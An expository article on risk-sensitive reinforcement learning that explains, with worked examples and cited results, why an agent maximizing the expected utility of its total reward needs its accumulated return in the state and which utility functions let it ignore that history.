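# How an agent's accumulated return changes the risks it takes

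## Total reward, utility and attitudes to risk

When an agent collects rewards over several steps, whether its total so far should affect its next choice depends on what it maximizes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, the usual objective is the expected sum of rewards, and an agent with that objective can ignore its total so far. An agent that maximizes the expected value of a curved or stepped function of the sum usually cannot. The same gamble in the same situation may be worth taking at one total and refusing at another. Similarly, a football team sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minute when it is a goal down, but not when it is a goal up.

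### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the agent observes a *state* and picks an *action*, then receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

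A state in this model has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The number of cans the robot has already collected doesn't affect where the next one turns up or how fast the battery drains, so the modeller leaves it out, which is harmless for the robot's usual objective.

An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *horizon* is the number of steps the agent plans for. The *return*, G, is the total reward of the episode. It equals R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T if all rewards count equally, or R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … if later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 keeps the sum finite when bounded rewards continue forever. The *accumulated return*, z, is the part of G that the agent has already collected.

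A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It can use the whole history of states, actions and rewards, but a *Markov policy* uses only the current state and possibly the time step.

### Why an expected total needs no memory

Suppose an agent has accumulated a return of z after t steps. Its expected final return is z plus γᵗ times the expected return from here on. Since z is the same for every available action, it doesn't affect which action has the highest expected final return. Two agents in the same state, one with a return of +1,000 so far and the other with −1,000, therefore rank their actions identically by expected return.

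Ordinary planning is tractable because the planner needs only one number per state, the best expected return obtainable from there. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the maximum, over actions, of the expected sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), a survey, gives the formal result for discounted problems without a final step. Under continuity and compactness conditions, one fixed rule from states to actions does as well as any policy, including those that use the full history. With a finite horizon, the rule may also have to depend on the number of steps left, since an action whose reward arrives in three steps is useless with two steps left.

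In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved that for any policy, under mild conditions, there is a Markov policy that takes each action in each state equally often on average, and so earns the same expected return. Their Markov policies choose actions using only the current state, not the time step. The two policies' returns can still vary by different amounts, as the paper's example illustrates. It has one state and two actions, "loop" and "end". One policy loops exactly ten times and then ends, while its Markov counterpart loops with probability 10/11 at every step. If each loop earns 1, with no discounting, both policies earn 10 on average. The first earns 10 every time, but the second may earn nothing or may earn 40. If 10 is the pass mark, the first policy always passes, while the second passes in only about 39% of episodes.

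### Utility and attitudes to risk

People often do not choose the option with the highest average payoff. In the St. Petersburg lottery, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Yet *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) reports that most people offer only around $10 for a ticket. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people average the *utility* of money, not the money itself. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person who owns $1,000 should pay at most $10.95 for the ticket, and a person who owns $100,000 at most $17.55.

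Applied to a decision process, a *utility function* U turns each possible return into a number, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number, E[U(G)]. To read off its attitude to risk, compare a gamble with its own average paid out for certain:

- A *risk-averse* agent prefers the certain average to the gamble. This is the case for every gamble exactly when U is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards and each further unit of return adds less than the last.
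- A *risk-seeking* agent prefers the gamble, and here U is convex, bending upwards.
- A *risk-neutral* agent is indifferent. Its U is a straight line, and maximizing expected utility comes to the same thing as maximizing expected return.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) gives the square root as a simple concave utility and the square as a convex one. A lottery that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use shows how much the shape matters. It has a 5% chance of paying 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payout is 50. Its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount with the same utility, is 2.50 for an agent with the square-root utility and about 224 for one with the square utility.

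Risk aversion need not be a mistake. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) describes a choice between $4.5 million for certain and a 50% chance of $10 million. Many people take the certain sum, even though its expected value is $500,000 lower. A planner that maximized expected reward for them would choose the gamble and leave them extremely unhappy half the time.

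A utility function can also be convex in some regions and concave in others, or have jumps. Koenig and Simmons imagine designing a robot for a race in which only first place counts. The designer knows that the robot is not much faster than its rivals, and perhaps a little slower, and does not care whether it comes second or last, so the robot should take chances. A single label such as "risk-averse" or "risk-seeking" is of little use for an agent with this kind of utility function. It is more useful to describe the agent's *local risk attitude*, which is whether it accepts a given gamble at its present accumulated return.

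### The utility of a total and a total of utilities

There are two ways to put a utility function into a decision process, and they are easy to confuse. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, write them side by side. Without discounting they are:

- the expected utility of the total, E[U(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)]
- the expected total of the utilities, E[U(R₁) + U(R₂) + … + U(R_T)]

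If U(x) = x, the utility of the total reward equals the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards. If U is curved, the two generally differ. For example, if U is the square root function and the rewards are 9 and 16, the utility of the total is √25 = 5, while the separate utilities add up to 3 + 4 = 7.

An agent's past rewards affect its choices only when it maximizes the expected utility of its total reward. If it maximizes the expected total of utilities instead, each U(Rₜ) is a new reward, fixed once step t is over. What the agent has already collected adds the same constant to every option, so a Markov policy suffices. Such an agent may be averse to risk at each step, but this aversion does not depend on its accumulated reward. With the utility of the total, U applies to the sum of the accumulated reward z and the rewards still to come, so z cannot be separated out as a constant.

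Whether a designer should apply the utility to each step's reward or to the total return depends on how the good or harm arises. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car that hits things. Injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light knocks do not add up to one heavy crash, so it makes sense to apply the utility to each impact and then add. Workers who handle a toxic substance are a mixed case. A large dose on one day does its own damage, which also calls for a utility per step. Smaller doses do harm through their total over the month, so a manager who wants to limit that harm has to track what each worker has already absorbed and adapt the schedule. Mertens and colleagues also describe a third objective, the utility of the average return, U(E[G]). With a single reward signal and a strictly increasing U, this ranks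 policies by expected return, so it introduces no attitude to risk. It becomes a separate problem when there are several reward signals to trade off.

Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, shows that adding up the utilities of separate bets can be a poor substitute for calculating the utility of the total winnings. The agent chooses between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000, with utility ln(1 + x). For a single choice, the certain $400 has the higher expected utility, 5.99 against 3.45. If these utilities are added up over repeated choices, the certain payment stays ahead by the same proportion, however many choices there are. But if the agent commits to six rounds and applies the logarithm to the final sum, six gambles have a slightly higher expected utility than six certain payments, 7.81 against 7.78, because good and bad luck largely even out.

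When an agent makes choices in sequence, it should value a second reward r₂, received after a first reward r₁, at U(r₁ + r₂) − U(r₁), which Megiddo calls the second reward's conditional utility. An agent with $400 would gain 0.692 in expected utility from another certain $400 or 0.625 from the gamble, so it takes the certain $400. An agent with $1,000 would gain 0.336 from the certain $400 or 0.346 from the gamble, so it gambles.

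### The best action can depend on the cost so far

Koenig and Simmons had made this point about planning programs thirty years earlier. They suspected that researchers ignored attitudes to risk because they assumed they could replace every cost with its utility and run the usual planner. Koenig and Simmons showed that this usually fails, and that in general the best action in a state can depend on the total cost the agent has already accumulated. For the underlying fact, they cite 1968 work by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

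In one example, all rewards are costs, and a total cost of c has utility −√c. Utility is convex in the total reward, −c, so the agent is risk-seeking. It reaches the same state by different routes, and there it must choose between a certain cost of 0.48 and an even gamble between costs of 0.10 and 1.00. The gamble's average cost is 0.55, so a risk-neutral agent always chooses the certain cost.

If the risk-seeking agent has already spent 0.10, the certain option brings its total to 0.58, with utility −0.762. The gamble brings the total to 0.20 or 1.10 with equal chances, with expected utility −0.748, so the agent gambles. If it has already spent 1.00, the certain option brings the total to 1.48, with utility −1.217. The gamble brings it to 1.10 or 2.00, with expected utility −1.232, so the agent takes the certain option. The agent is still risk-seeking, but less so, because its utility curve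 gets closer to a straight line as costs accumulate. Its preference for risk is now too weak to outweigh the gamble's higher average cost.

A planner can no longer store one value and one best action per state, because both can depend on the route the agent took to get there. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) write in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that the state lacks the information the agent needs to decide correctly, unless the utility is linear or exponential.

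### A bet at plus five and at minus five

The effect is stronger, and the arithmetic simpler, when the utility function has a jump. Suppose U is 1 for amounts above zero and 0 otherwise. After its first step, an agent has a total of +5 or −5 with equal probability, and the state is otherwise the same. It can stop, or take one bet with a 40% chance of winning 10 and a 60% chance of losing 10. Rewards are not discounted. The table gives the value of each option under three objectives. The first is the expected return. The second is the probability of finishing above zero, which is the expected utility when U is applied to the total. The third is the expected number of steps with a positive reward, which is the result of applying U to each reward separately.

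| Objective | Stop at +5 | Bet at +5 | Stop at −5 | Bet at −5 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 3 | −5 | −7 | Stop at both |
| Probability of a total above zero | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% | Stop at +5, bet at −5 |
| Expected number of positive rewards | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Bet at both |

The bet loses 2 on average from either position, so the agent that maximizes expected return never takes it. The agent that counts positive rewards always takes it, since it adds a 40% chance of another one. Only the agent whose utility applies to the total behaves differently at the two scores. It declines the bet at +5, where it has already succeeded and could only put that at risk, but accepts at −5 because the bet is its only chance of success.

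Hayes and colleagues describe investment bankers before the crash of 2008 in the same position. Their salaries were safe whatever they lost, but their bonuses depended on their returns, so after a loss only an increasingly risky strategy could still produce a bonus. They offer this as an illustration of the incentive, not as data on what bankers did. The agent in Koenig and Simmons's example shifts in the opposite direction, gambling while its costs are low and playing safe once they are high. Knowing that an agent's utility is nonlinear is therefore not enough to tell whether it will take more or less risk after doing badly.

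An agent that ignores its score can finish above zero in at most 50% of episodes. Always stopping succeeds in 50%, always betting succeeds in 40%, and any random mixture of the two falls between those figures. Stopping at +5 and betting at −5 succeeds in 70% of episodes, but lowers the expected return from 0 to −1. The agent needs to tell +5 from −5 to follow this rule, so the state must include its score.

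## Adding accumulated return to the state

An agent that needs to know its accumulated return can include it in the state. The *augmented state* is the pair (s, z), where s is the ordinary state and z is the accumulated return. With these pairs as states, the problem is again a Markov decision process, so the usual planning methods work, although there are more states to plan for.

### The construction

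Consider an episode of T steps without discounting:

- The agent begins in its ordinary starting state with z = 0.
- At each step t, it observes s and z and picks an action. It receives a reward r and enters a new state s′, and its accumulated return becomes z′ = z + r.
- After the last step, the outcome is worth U(z).

The planner starts from the end and works backwards, using two equations:

- V_T(s, z) = U(z)
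- Vₜ(s, z) = the maximum, over actions, of E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, z + r)]

Vₜ(s, z) is the *continuation value*, the expected utility if the agent starts from (s, z) at step t and acts optimally. The ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward r to the value of the next state, but here r is added to the accumulated return z, and utility depends only on the final z.

The bet at +5 or −5 illustrates the recursion when the agent maximizes its chance of finishing above zero. The continuation value is 1 at +5, where the agent stops, and 0.4 at −5, where it bets. The agent is equally likely to reach either score on the first step, so the value before that step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is the best rule's 70% success rate. The continuation value also depends on the step number, which determines how many bets are left. At −15, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with two bets left and 0 with one.

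### Why the rest of the history drops out

Besides s, z and t, a history records the order of the rewards and the states the agent passed through. An agent that maximizes expected utility can ignore this extra information, which can be shown by working backward from the end. After the last step, utility depends only on z. One step earlier, the chances of each next state and reward depend only on s and the action, so two agents with the same s and z face the same options with the same values. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, prove the result this way for random rewards and any continuous, strictly increasing U.

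Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result that covers every policy, not only the best one. They assume a fixed number of steps and rewards fully determined by the state and action. For any policy, some policy using only s, z and t produces exactly the same probability distribution of the final total, even if the original policy randomizes or uses the whole history.

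Suppose that at step 5 an agent is in state s with a total of 3, and is equally likely to have arrived by a northern or a southern route. Its policy turns left after the northern route and right after the southern one. If a coin flip between left and right replaces this rule, each action occurs at (s, 3) as often as before. The next state and reward depend only on s and the action, so each pair of state and total at step 6 also occurs as often as before. Making the same kind of replacement at every step leaves the distribution of the final total unchanged. The argument also works with random rewards if their probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

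Laroche and colleagues used similar averaging to match expected returns, but their Markov policy merged histories with different scores, which could change the spread of returns. On the augmented state, the averaging merges only histories with the same score, so the spread stays the same. If each loop earns one point, the policy that loops exactly ten times can be written as looping while the score z is below 10, then ending.

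Lepel and Barakat's result applies to any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total, not on the path to it. It doesn't cover, for example, an agent that must never let its running total fall below zero, because that agent also has to remember whether the total has already done so.

The result also doesn't guarantee that the backward recursion will find the best policy. The recursion relies on weighting utilities by their true probabilities, so the Bellman equation fails under cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that also distorts the probabilities. Lepel and Barakat show that the best policy may then have to randomize, which an expected-utility maximizer never needs to do.

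### Where the method came from

The idea goes back to two 1977 papers by the economist David Kreps, who studied decision processes whose utility could depend on the whole history. Kreps made such problems manageable by condensing the history into what he called a summary. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott applied the idea to average value-at-risk, also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. Their policies for discounted costs, over both finite and infinite horizons, depended on the state and a running summary of past costs.

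Three years later, Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to any continuous, strictly increasing U. They wrote the recursion for an agent that minimizes a function of its total cost, and noted that it works the same way for rewards, with a maximum in place of the minimum. Their conditions guarantee that a best policy exists.

Sometimes the state already includes the accumulated return, so it doesn't need an extra variable. In Bäuerle and Rieder's casino example, a gambler decides before each game how much to stake. The state is the gambler's capital, which is the starting capital plus all winnings so far.

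### Setting a target through the starting value

The score can start at a chosen value c₀ instead of zero. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the sum of c₀ and the accumulated return the *stock*. Without discounting, the agent then maximizes E[U(c₀ + G)], where G is the return of the episode.

A designer can set a target for the return by choosing the agent's starting stock, c₀. Pires and colleagues describe an agent that collects apples for a reward of 1 each, with the utility −|x|, which is highest when the final stock x is zero. The agent collects three apples if it starts with a stock of −3 and two if it starts with −2. A designer who wants the return to exceed a target g can set c₀ = −g and give a utility of 1 to any final stock above zero.

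One policy can serve many targets, because changing the target only requires changing the value of the stock. With ordinary rewards, the designer would need a different reward function, and perhaps a separately trained agent, for each number of apples.

This also means that past success is interchangeable with a lower target. An agent that has collected 8 towards a target of 10 and an agent that has collected nothing towards a target of 2 both have a stock of −2. If they are in the same state with the same number of steps left, the same actions are best for both.

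### Discounting and the stock

With discounting, a reward r at step t adds γᵗr to the total, where the first step is t = 0. The pair (s, z) is then not enough, because the agent also needs to know how much future rewards will count. If the number of steps is fixed, the policy already uses t, so the planner only has to replace z + r with z + γᵗr.

Over an infinite horizon, the planner would need a separate rule for each of infinitely many steps. Bäuerle and Ott's solution, in the form that Pires and colleagues use, is to measure the stock in the units of the current step:

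c′ = (c + r)/γ

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the target is a discounted total of 10, so the stock starts at −10. A first reward of 4 leaves a shortfall of 6. The next reward is multiplied by 0.9, so it would have to be 6/0.9 = 6.67 to close the gap, and the new stock is −6.67. If the next reward is zero, the stock falls to −7.41, because any remaining shortfall is divided by 0.9 at each step.

After t steps, the starting value plus the whole discounted return equals γᵗ(c + Gₜ), where Gₜ is the return from step t on, measured in current units. The agent can therefore ignore γᵗ and plan with c + Gₜ, but only if γᵗ doesn't change its preferences.

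For some utilities, the scale of the total affects which choice is best. Suppose that U is 1 for a total above 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the agent has taken one step with γ = 0.9. It can make c + Gₜ, the total in current units, equal to 1.05 for certain, or take an even gamble between 0 and 2. In these units, the certain option appears to succeed every time. But the true total is 0.9 times as large, which gives 0.945 for the certain option and 0 or 1.8 for the gamble, so only the gamble can succeed.

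Pires and colleagues call an objective *indifferent to γ* if shrinking all totals by a factor of γ never reverses a preference. A utility has this property when U(γx) = kU(x) + (1 − k)U(0) for some positive k no greater than 1. Power functions centred on zero and a step function at zero both meet this condition. The table shows their theory's guarantees for planning on the stock alone.

| Utility of the final stock x | Purpose | Discounting, finite horizon | Discounting, infinite horizon |
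|---|---|---|---|
| x | Maximize the expected return | Works | Works |
| −\|x\| | Land close to a target | Works | Works |
| x if negative, otherwise 0 | Avoid a shortfall | Works | Works |
| −x² | Land close to a target, with large misses weighted more | Works | No guarantee |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Exceed a target | Works | Can fail |
| 1 if x > m, for a nonzero m | Exceed a target by a margin | No guarantee | No guarantee |

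A designer can avoid the problem in the last row by including the margin in the starting stock, which moves the step back to zero.

The infinite-horizon column is stricter because its guarantee requires a Lipschitz utility, one whose slope never exceeds some fixed limit. Pires and colleagues give an example of how planning can fail with a step-function utility. An agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 and end the episode. Its utility is 1 for any discounted total above zero. However long it has waited, taking the reward later would still give a positive total, so waiting one more step never appears to lower its utility. A planner that looks one step ahead at a time can therefore choose to wait forever and earn nothing.

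Bäuerle and Rieder handle discounting differently, by keeping z as it is and adding the current discount weight γᵗ to the state as a third component. This method doesn't require indifference to γ. When rewards are positive and bounded, it works for any continuous, strictly increasing U over a finite horizon. Over an infinite horizon, it works if U is also concave or convex. For power and logarithmic utilities, the ratio z/γᵗ can replace z and γᵗ in the state. This ratio equals the stock when the stock starts at zero.

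*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends the stock to other patterns of discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, for instance, a reward after t steps might have the weight 1/(1 + t). The first step of delay then halves a reward's value, while the tenth reduces it by only one eleventh. A person who discounts this way may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, yet prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365.

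The stock update has the same form, but its divisor is now the ratio of the next weight to the current one, so it changes from step to step. For a known, finite horizon, Moghimi and colleagues let the policy depend on the step number and multiply the stock and future return by the current weight before applying the utility. The planner then always evaluates the original total, so the objective no longer has to be indifferent to γ. It can be, for example, the mean return minus a penalty for variance, which the stock alone cannot handle under discounting.

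Infinite horizons remain harder because the hyperbolic ratio approaches 1, and the usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge no longer works. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the ratio below 1, so that discounting in the distant future becomes ordinary exponential discounting. They also prove that with smooth, strictly increasing utilities and bounded rewards, the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral one over time. This happens because the remaining rewards eventually count for so little that the utility curve is almost straight over the range they can affect. With an exponential utility, an agent can switch to maximizing expected return at a late step and lose at most a constant times the square of the remaining discount weight.

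### The same agent with an ordinary reward

A planner can also turn the utility of the total into ordinary rewards. Without discounting, Pires and colleagues define a new reward for each step as

U(new stock) − U(old stock)

Over an episode, these rewards sum to U(final stock) − U(c₀), because every intermediate term cancels. Since U(c₀) is constant, a policy that maximizes the expected sum also maximizes the expected utility. Megiddo calls each step's new reward the conditional utility of that step's original reward.

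In the bet example, the first step earns a new reward of 1 if it leads to +5 and 0 if it leads to −5. Stopping earns 0 from either score. The bet earns the following:

| Score before the bet | New reward for a win | New reward for a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximizes the expected sum of these rewards stops at +5 and bets at −5, just as before. Its expected sum is 0.7, the same as its probability of success.

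An agent that gambles when behind and plays safe when ahead can be an ordinary reward maximizer whose state includes its accumulated return. This equivalence requires the agent to observe its accumulated return. If it saw only the ordinary state, the same bet would earn −0.6 on average in some episodes and 0.4 in others, and the agent could not tell which kind of episode it was in.

With discounting, the new reward is kU(new stock) − U(old stock) + (1 − k)U(0), where k comes from the condition for indifference to γ and is also the discount factor for the new rewards. The terms again cancel, leaving the utility of the discounted total minus U(c₀). Pires and colleagues require k to be below 1 if γ is below 1, and U to be Lipschitz if the horizon is infinite. They note that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already used a reward of this kind in a 2011 model of how animals regulate internal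 states such as hunger.

### Objectives that no such reward can express

This method works only for expected utilities and, under discounting, only for those that are indifferent to γ. Pires and colleagues prove that no other objective reduces to an expected sum of rewards on the stock-augmented state.

One of their examples is an objective that is 1 if a negative return is impossible and 0 otherwise. Under this objective, a one-in-a-million chance of a negative return is as bad as a guaranteed negative return. No expected utility behaves like this, because a tiny change in probability can only change an expected utility by a correspondingly tiny amount.

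In another example, the agent's goal is to match a target distribution of returns, such as 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from this target, but an even mixture of the two matches it exactly. Expected utility cannot represent this preference for the mixture, because if the two original options have equal expected utility, the mixture has the same expected utility.

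CVaR isn't an expected utility either, but maximizing it becomes an expected-utility problem once the planner has chosen a suitable starting stock.

Pires and colleagues study *distributional dynamic programming*, another planning method that can optimize some of these objectives. It stores a distribution of future returns for each augmented state instead of a single value. Over a finite horizon without discounting, it can optimize the rule that treats any risk of a negative return as equally unacceptable. It cannot optimize the distance to a 50–50 pattern, because that objective depends only on the overall mixture, so the planner cannot evaluate each augmented state separately.

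### What the extra number costs

Adding only the accumulated return to the state creates far fewer augmented states than adding the full history. With 10 states and 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ possible sequences of states. If each reward is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, there are only 21 possible totals, so there are at most 210 augmented states at any step.

Discounting removes much of this advantage. With γ = 0.9, each of the 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible sequences of twenty rewards of 0 or 1 has a different discounted total. If rewards can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many possible totals.

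The usual remedy is to round the score to a grid. Wu and Xu prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the utility U is Lipschitz, the resulting error in the optimal value is at most the number of steps left times the steepest slope of U times the grid spacing. With 50 steps, a slope of at most 1 and a spacing of 0.01, the error at the start is at most 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 50. The grid then has 5,001 possible scores for each ordinary state.

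The proof relies on the fact that under the best policy, a small change in the score changes the expected utility only slightly. Other policies may lack this property. Wu and Xu give the example of a policy that takes a good action when the score is a rational number and a bad one when it is irrational. Under that policy, two scores can be arbitrarily close and still lead to quite different results.

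Utilities with steps have no such guarantee. If success requires a total of 10, rounding 9.99 up to 10 turns a failure into a success, and even a finer grid can round totals just below 10 up to it. But if the rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, a grid of whole numbers is exact, so this problem doesn't arise.

Computation time rises quickly with the number of kinds of reward the agent has to track. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, consider a taxi that must serve several queues of passengers fairly, so the best next trip depends on how often each queue has been served. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, runs the backward recursion on accumulated rewards rounded down to multiples of a width w. With T steps and d kinds of reward, its running time grows in proportion to (T/w)ᵈ. For 100 steps and w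 = 1, that factor is 100 for one kind of reward, 10,000 for two and 10 billion for five.

For utilities without sudden jumps, the algorithm comes within any chosen error of the best expected utility if the width w is small enough. More steps require a smaller width, so with a single kind of reward, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the running time. The calculations for different scores at the same step are independent, so they can run in parallel, which was about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than running them on an ordinary one.

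Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm with w = 1 on taxi tasks and on a game in which the agent gathers resources while avoiding enemies. It had the highest average score in 19 of 22 comparisons with four simpler methods. With five passenger queues and a utility that is higher when the queues are served evenly, it scored 2.31, against 1.18 for the best alternative. But when the goal was to do as well as possible for the worse-served of two queues, it scored 3.00, while a method that switched between single-queue policies scored 4.07. An exact plan would have scored at least as high as the switching method, so the coarse rounding probably lowered the algorithm's score. The test environments involved no chance, so the tests measured how well the algorithm balances several rewards, not its attitude to risk.

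Learning in an unknown environment takes fewer samples than the number of augmented states suggests. In the standard setting, the accumulated return affects which action the agent should take, but not the chances of each next state and reward after that action. Wu and Xu's algorithm therefore estimates these chances once for every state, action and step, and reuses the estimates at every level of accumulated return. The number of samples that guarantees a near-optimal policy still grows as the seventh power of the episode length, while the known lower bound for risk-neutral learning grows as the fourth power.

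A grid over scores doesn't help when there are already too many ordinary states to list. Peng and colleagues suggest giving a neural network the accumulated reward as an extra input, so that it doesn't have to process the whole past. Pires and colleagues built a deep learning agent that receives its stock as an input.

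## Which utility functions make the past matter, and in which direction

For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the shape of the utility function U determines whether the agent can ignore its accumulated return, and whether a loss makes it bolder or more cautious. If the agent can ignore the return, a planner doesn't have to store it, which avoids multiplying the number of states the planner has to handle.

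### The condition for ignoring the past

Suppose rewards are not discounted, and an agent that has accumulated z chooses between lotteries over the rest of its reward, x. It ranks them by the expected value of U(z + x). An agent that starts from zero ranks the same lotteries by the expected value of U(x). The past never matters if these two rankings agree for every z and every pair of lotteries.

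John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem says when this happens. Two utility functions rank all lotteries alike exactly when one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Here the multiple and the constant can depend on z, so the condition is

U(z + x) = a(z) + b(z)U(x), with b(z) > 0

Suppose U is continuous and strictly increasing. Subtracting a constant from U changes no ranking, so we can set U(0) = 0. The rest takes four steps:

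- Setting x = 0 gives a(z) = U(z), so U(z + x) = U(z) + b(z)U(x).
- Swapping z and x leaves the left side unchanged, so U(z) + b(z)U(x) = U(x) + b(x)U(z). Rearranging gives (b(z) − 1)/U(z) = (b(x) − 1)/U(x) for all nonzero z and x. Both sides must therefore equal some constant k, and b(z) = 1 + kU(z).
- If k = 0, then U(z + x) = U(z) + U(x). The only continuous functions with this property are U(x) = cx.
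- If k is not 0, multiplying the first equation by k and adding 1 gives b(z + x) = b(z)b(x). The only continuous, positive functions with this property are exponentials, b(z) = e^(λz), so U(x) = (e^(λx) − 1)/k.

An agent with a continuous, increasing utility can therefore ignore its past in every problem only if that utility is affine (a straight line) or exponential. With any other such utility, the ranking of some pair of lotteries depends on z. Farquhar and Nakamura (1987), in *Constant Exchange Risk Properties*, described the equivalent result for single gambles as known. Lepel and Barakat credit Bäuerle and Rieder with the version for Markov decision processes.

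An agent with exponential utility still cares about risk, but its accumulated return doesn't change how much. If U(x) = −e^(−kx), which is risk-averse for positive k, an accumulated return of z multiplies the utility of every option by e^(−kz), so their ranking stays the same. Suppose a bet wins 10 with probability 55% and loses 10 otherwise. The agent accepts if 0.55e^(−10k) + 0.45e^(10k) is below 1, which holds for positive k below about 0.020. An agent with k = 0.01 therefore accepts whether its total is +1,000 or −1,000, and an agent with k = 0.03 refuses at both totals.

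The same factor simplifies planning. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the continuation value equals e^(λz) times a function of the ordinary state and the number of steps left, so the planner only has to store that function.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive a broader version of the condition from preferences. They assume that an agent's ranking of possible futures from a state never depends on how it reached that state. They prove that each transition must then add a number to the utility and multiply the utility of everything afterwards by a positive factor. For the exponential U(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), a reward r adds U(r) and multiplies the utility of the rest by e^(−kr). In effect, the exponential agent adds up ordinary rewards with a discount factor that depends on each reward.

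Learning agents can also leave out the score, though exponentials of large totals can cause numerical problems. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart, with λ set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 or 1. When the network estimated the exponential of the total directly, the agent learned an optimal policy at only one of the four settings. It succeeded at all four when the network estimated the logarithm of that quantity and the training procedure normalized and clipped the updates.

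### What planning without the score can optimize

Perhaps a planner could handle other objectives if it kept more information about the future. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) tested this in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, using distributional dynamic programming on the ordinary state instead of the augmented one. At each state and step, their planner picks the action whose distribution of remaining returns scores highest under the objective.

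Some planning methods store the whole distribution of future returns but not the return accumulated so far. Among objectives that change continuously with the distribution, these methods can exactly optimize only the mean, exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions in the same way as one of these, if they must work in every undiscounted problem with a finite horizon. They cannot do this for CVaR, for example. Storing whole distributions therefore doesn't extend the list of objectives that a planner can optimize exactly without tracking the accumulated return.

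The proof uses two properties that such an objective must have. First, if one distribution ranks above another, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportions must not reverse the order. Any continuous objective with this property is equivalent to an expected utility. Second, adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the order either, because the planner ranks the remaining returns without information about what the agent has already collected.

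To find which utilities have the second property, Marthe and colleagues take an even gamble between 0 and h and the certain amount that is equally good. The two must stay equally good when we add any amount x to both. Differentiating this equality twice with respect to h and then setting h to zero gives U″(x) = βU′(x), with the same constant β at every x. The solutions are again affine and exponential functions.

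A small example shows how the method fails for the square-root utility. The agent first receives 100, and then chooses between 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 12. Looking only at the remaining return, the planner prefers the certain 4, which has utility 2, to the gamble, which has expected utility 1.73. But with the first 100 included, the choice is between 104 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 112, and the gamble has the higher expected utility, 10.29 against 10.20.

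In this example, the best policy is still Markov, since the agent always arrives with 100 and should always gamble, but the backward recursion doesn't find it. If the first reward were 0 or 100 with equal probability, the agent should take the certain 4 after a reward of 0 and gamble after a reward of 100, and no Markov policy could do both.

The result is consistent with the success of planning on the augmented state, which includes the score. The exemption for exponential utilities also assumes that the agent weights outcomes by their true probabilities. In an example from Lepel and Barakat, an agent with exponential utility distorts the probabilities and has no optimal Markov policy.

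### Discounting and the exponential agent

With discounting, the total return at step t is z + γᵗGₜ, where Gₜ is the return from then on, discounted to step t. Its exponential utility is e^(λz) times e^(λγᵗGₜ). The first factor is the same for every option, so the agent can still ignore z. But its attitude to risk in Gₜ now depends on λγᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as time passes, so the agent has to know the time step even with an infinite horizon. In their 2005 paper, Liu and Koenig note that in some discounted problems, every optimal policy for an exponential utility changes over time.

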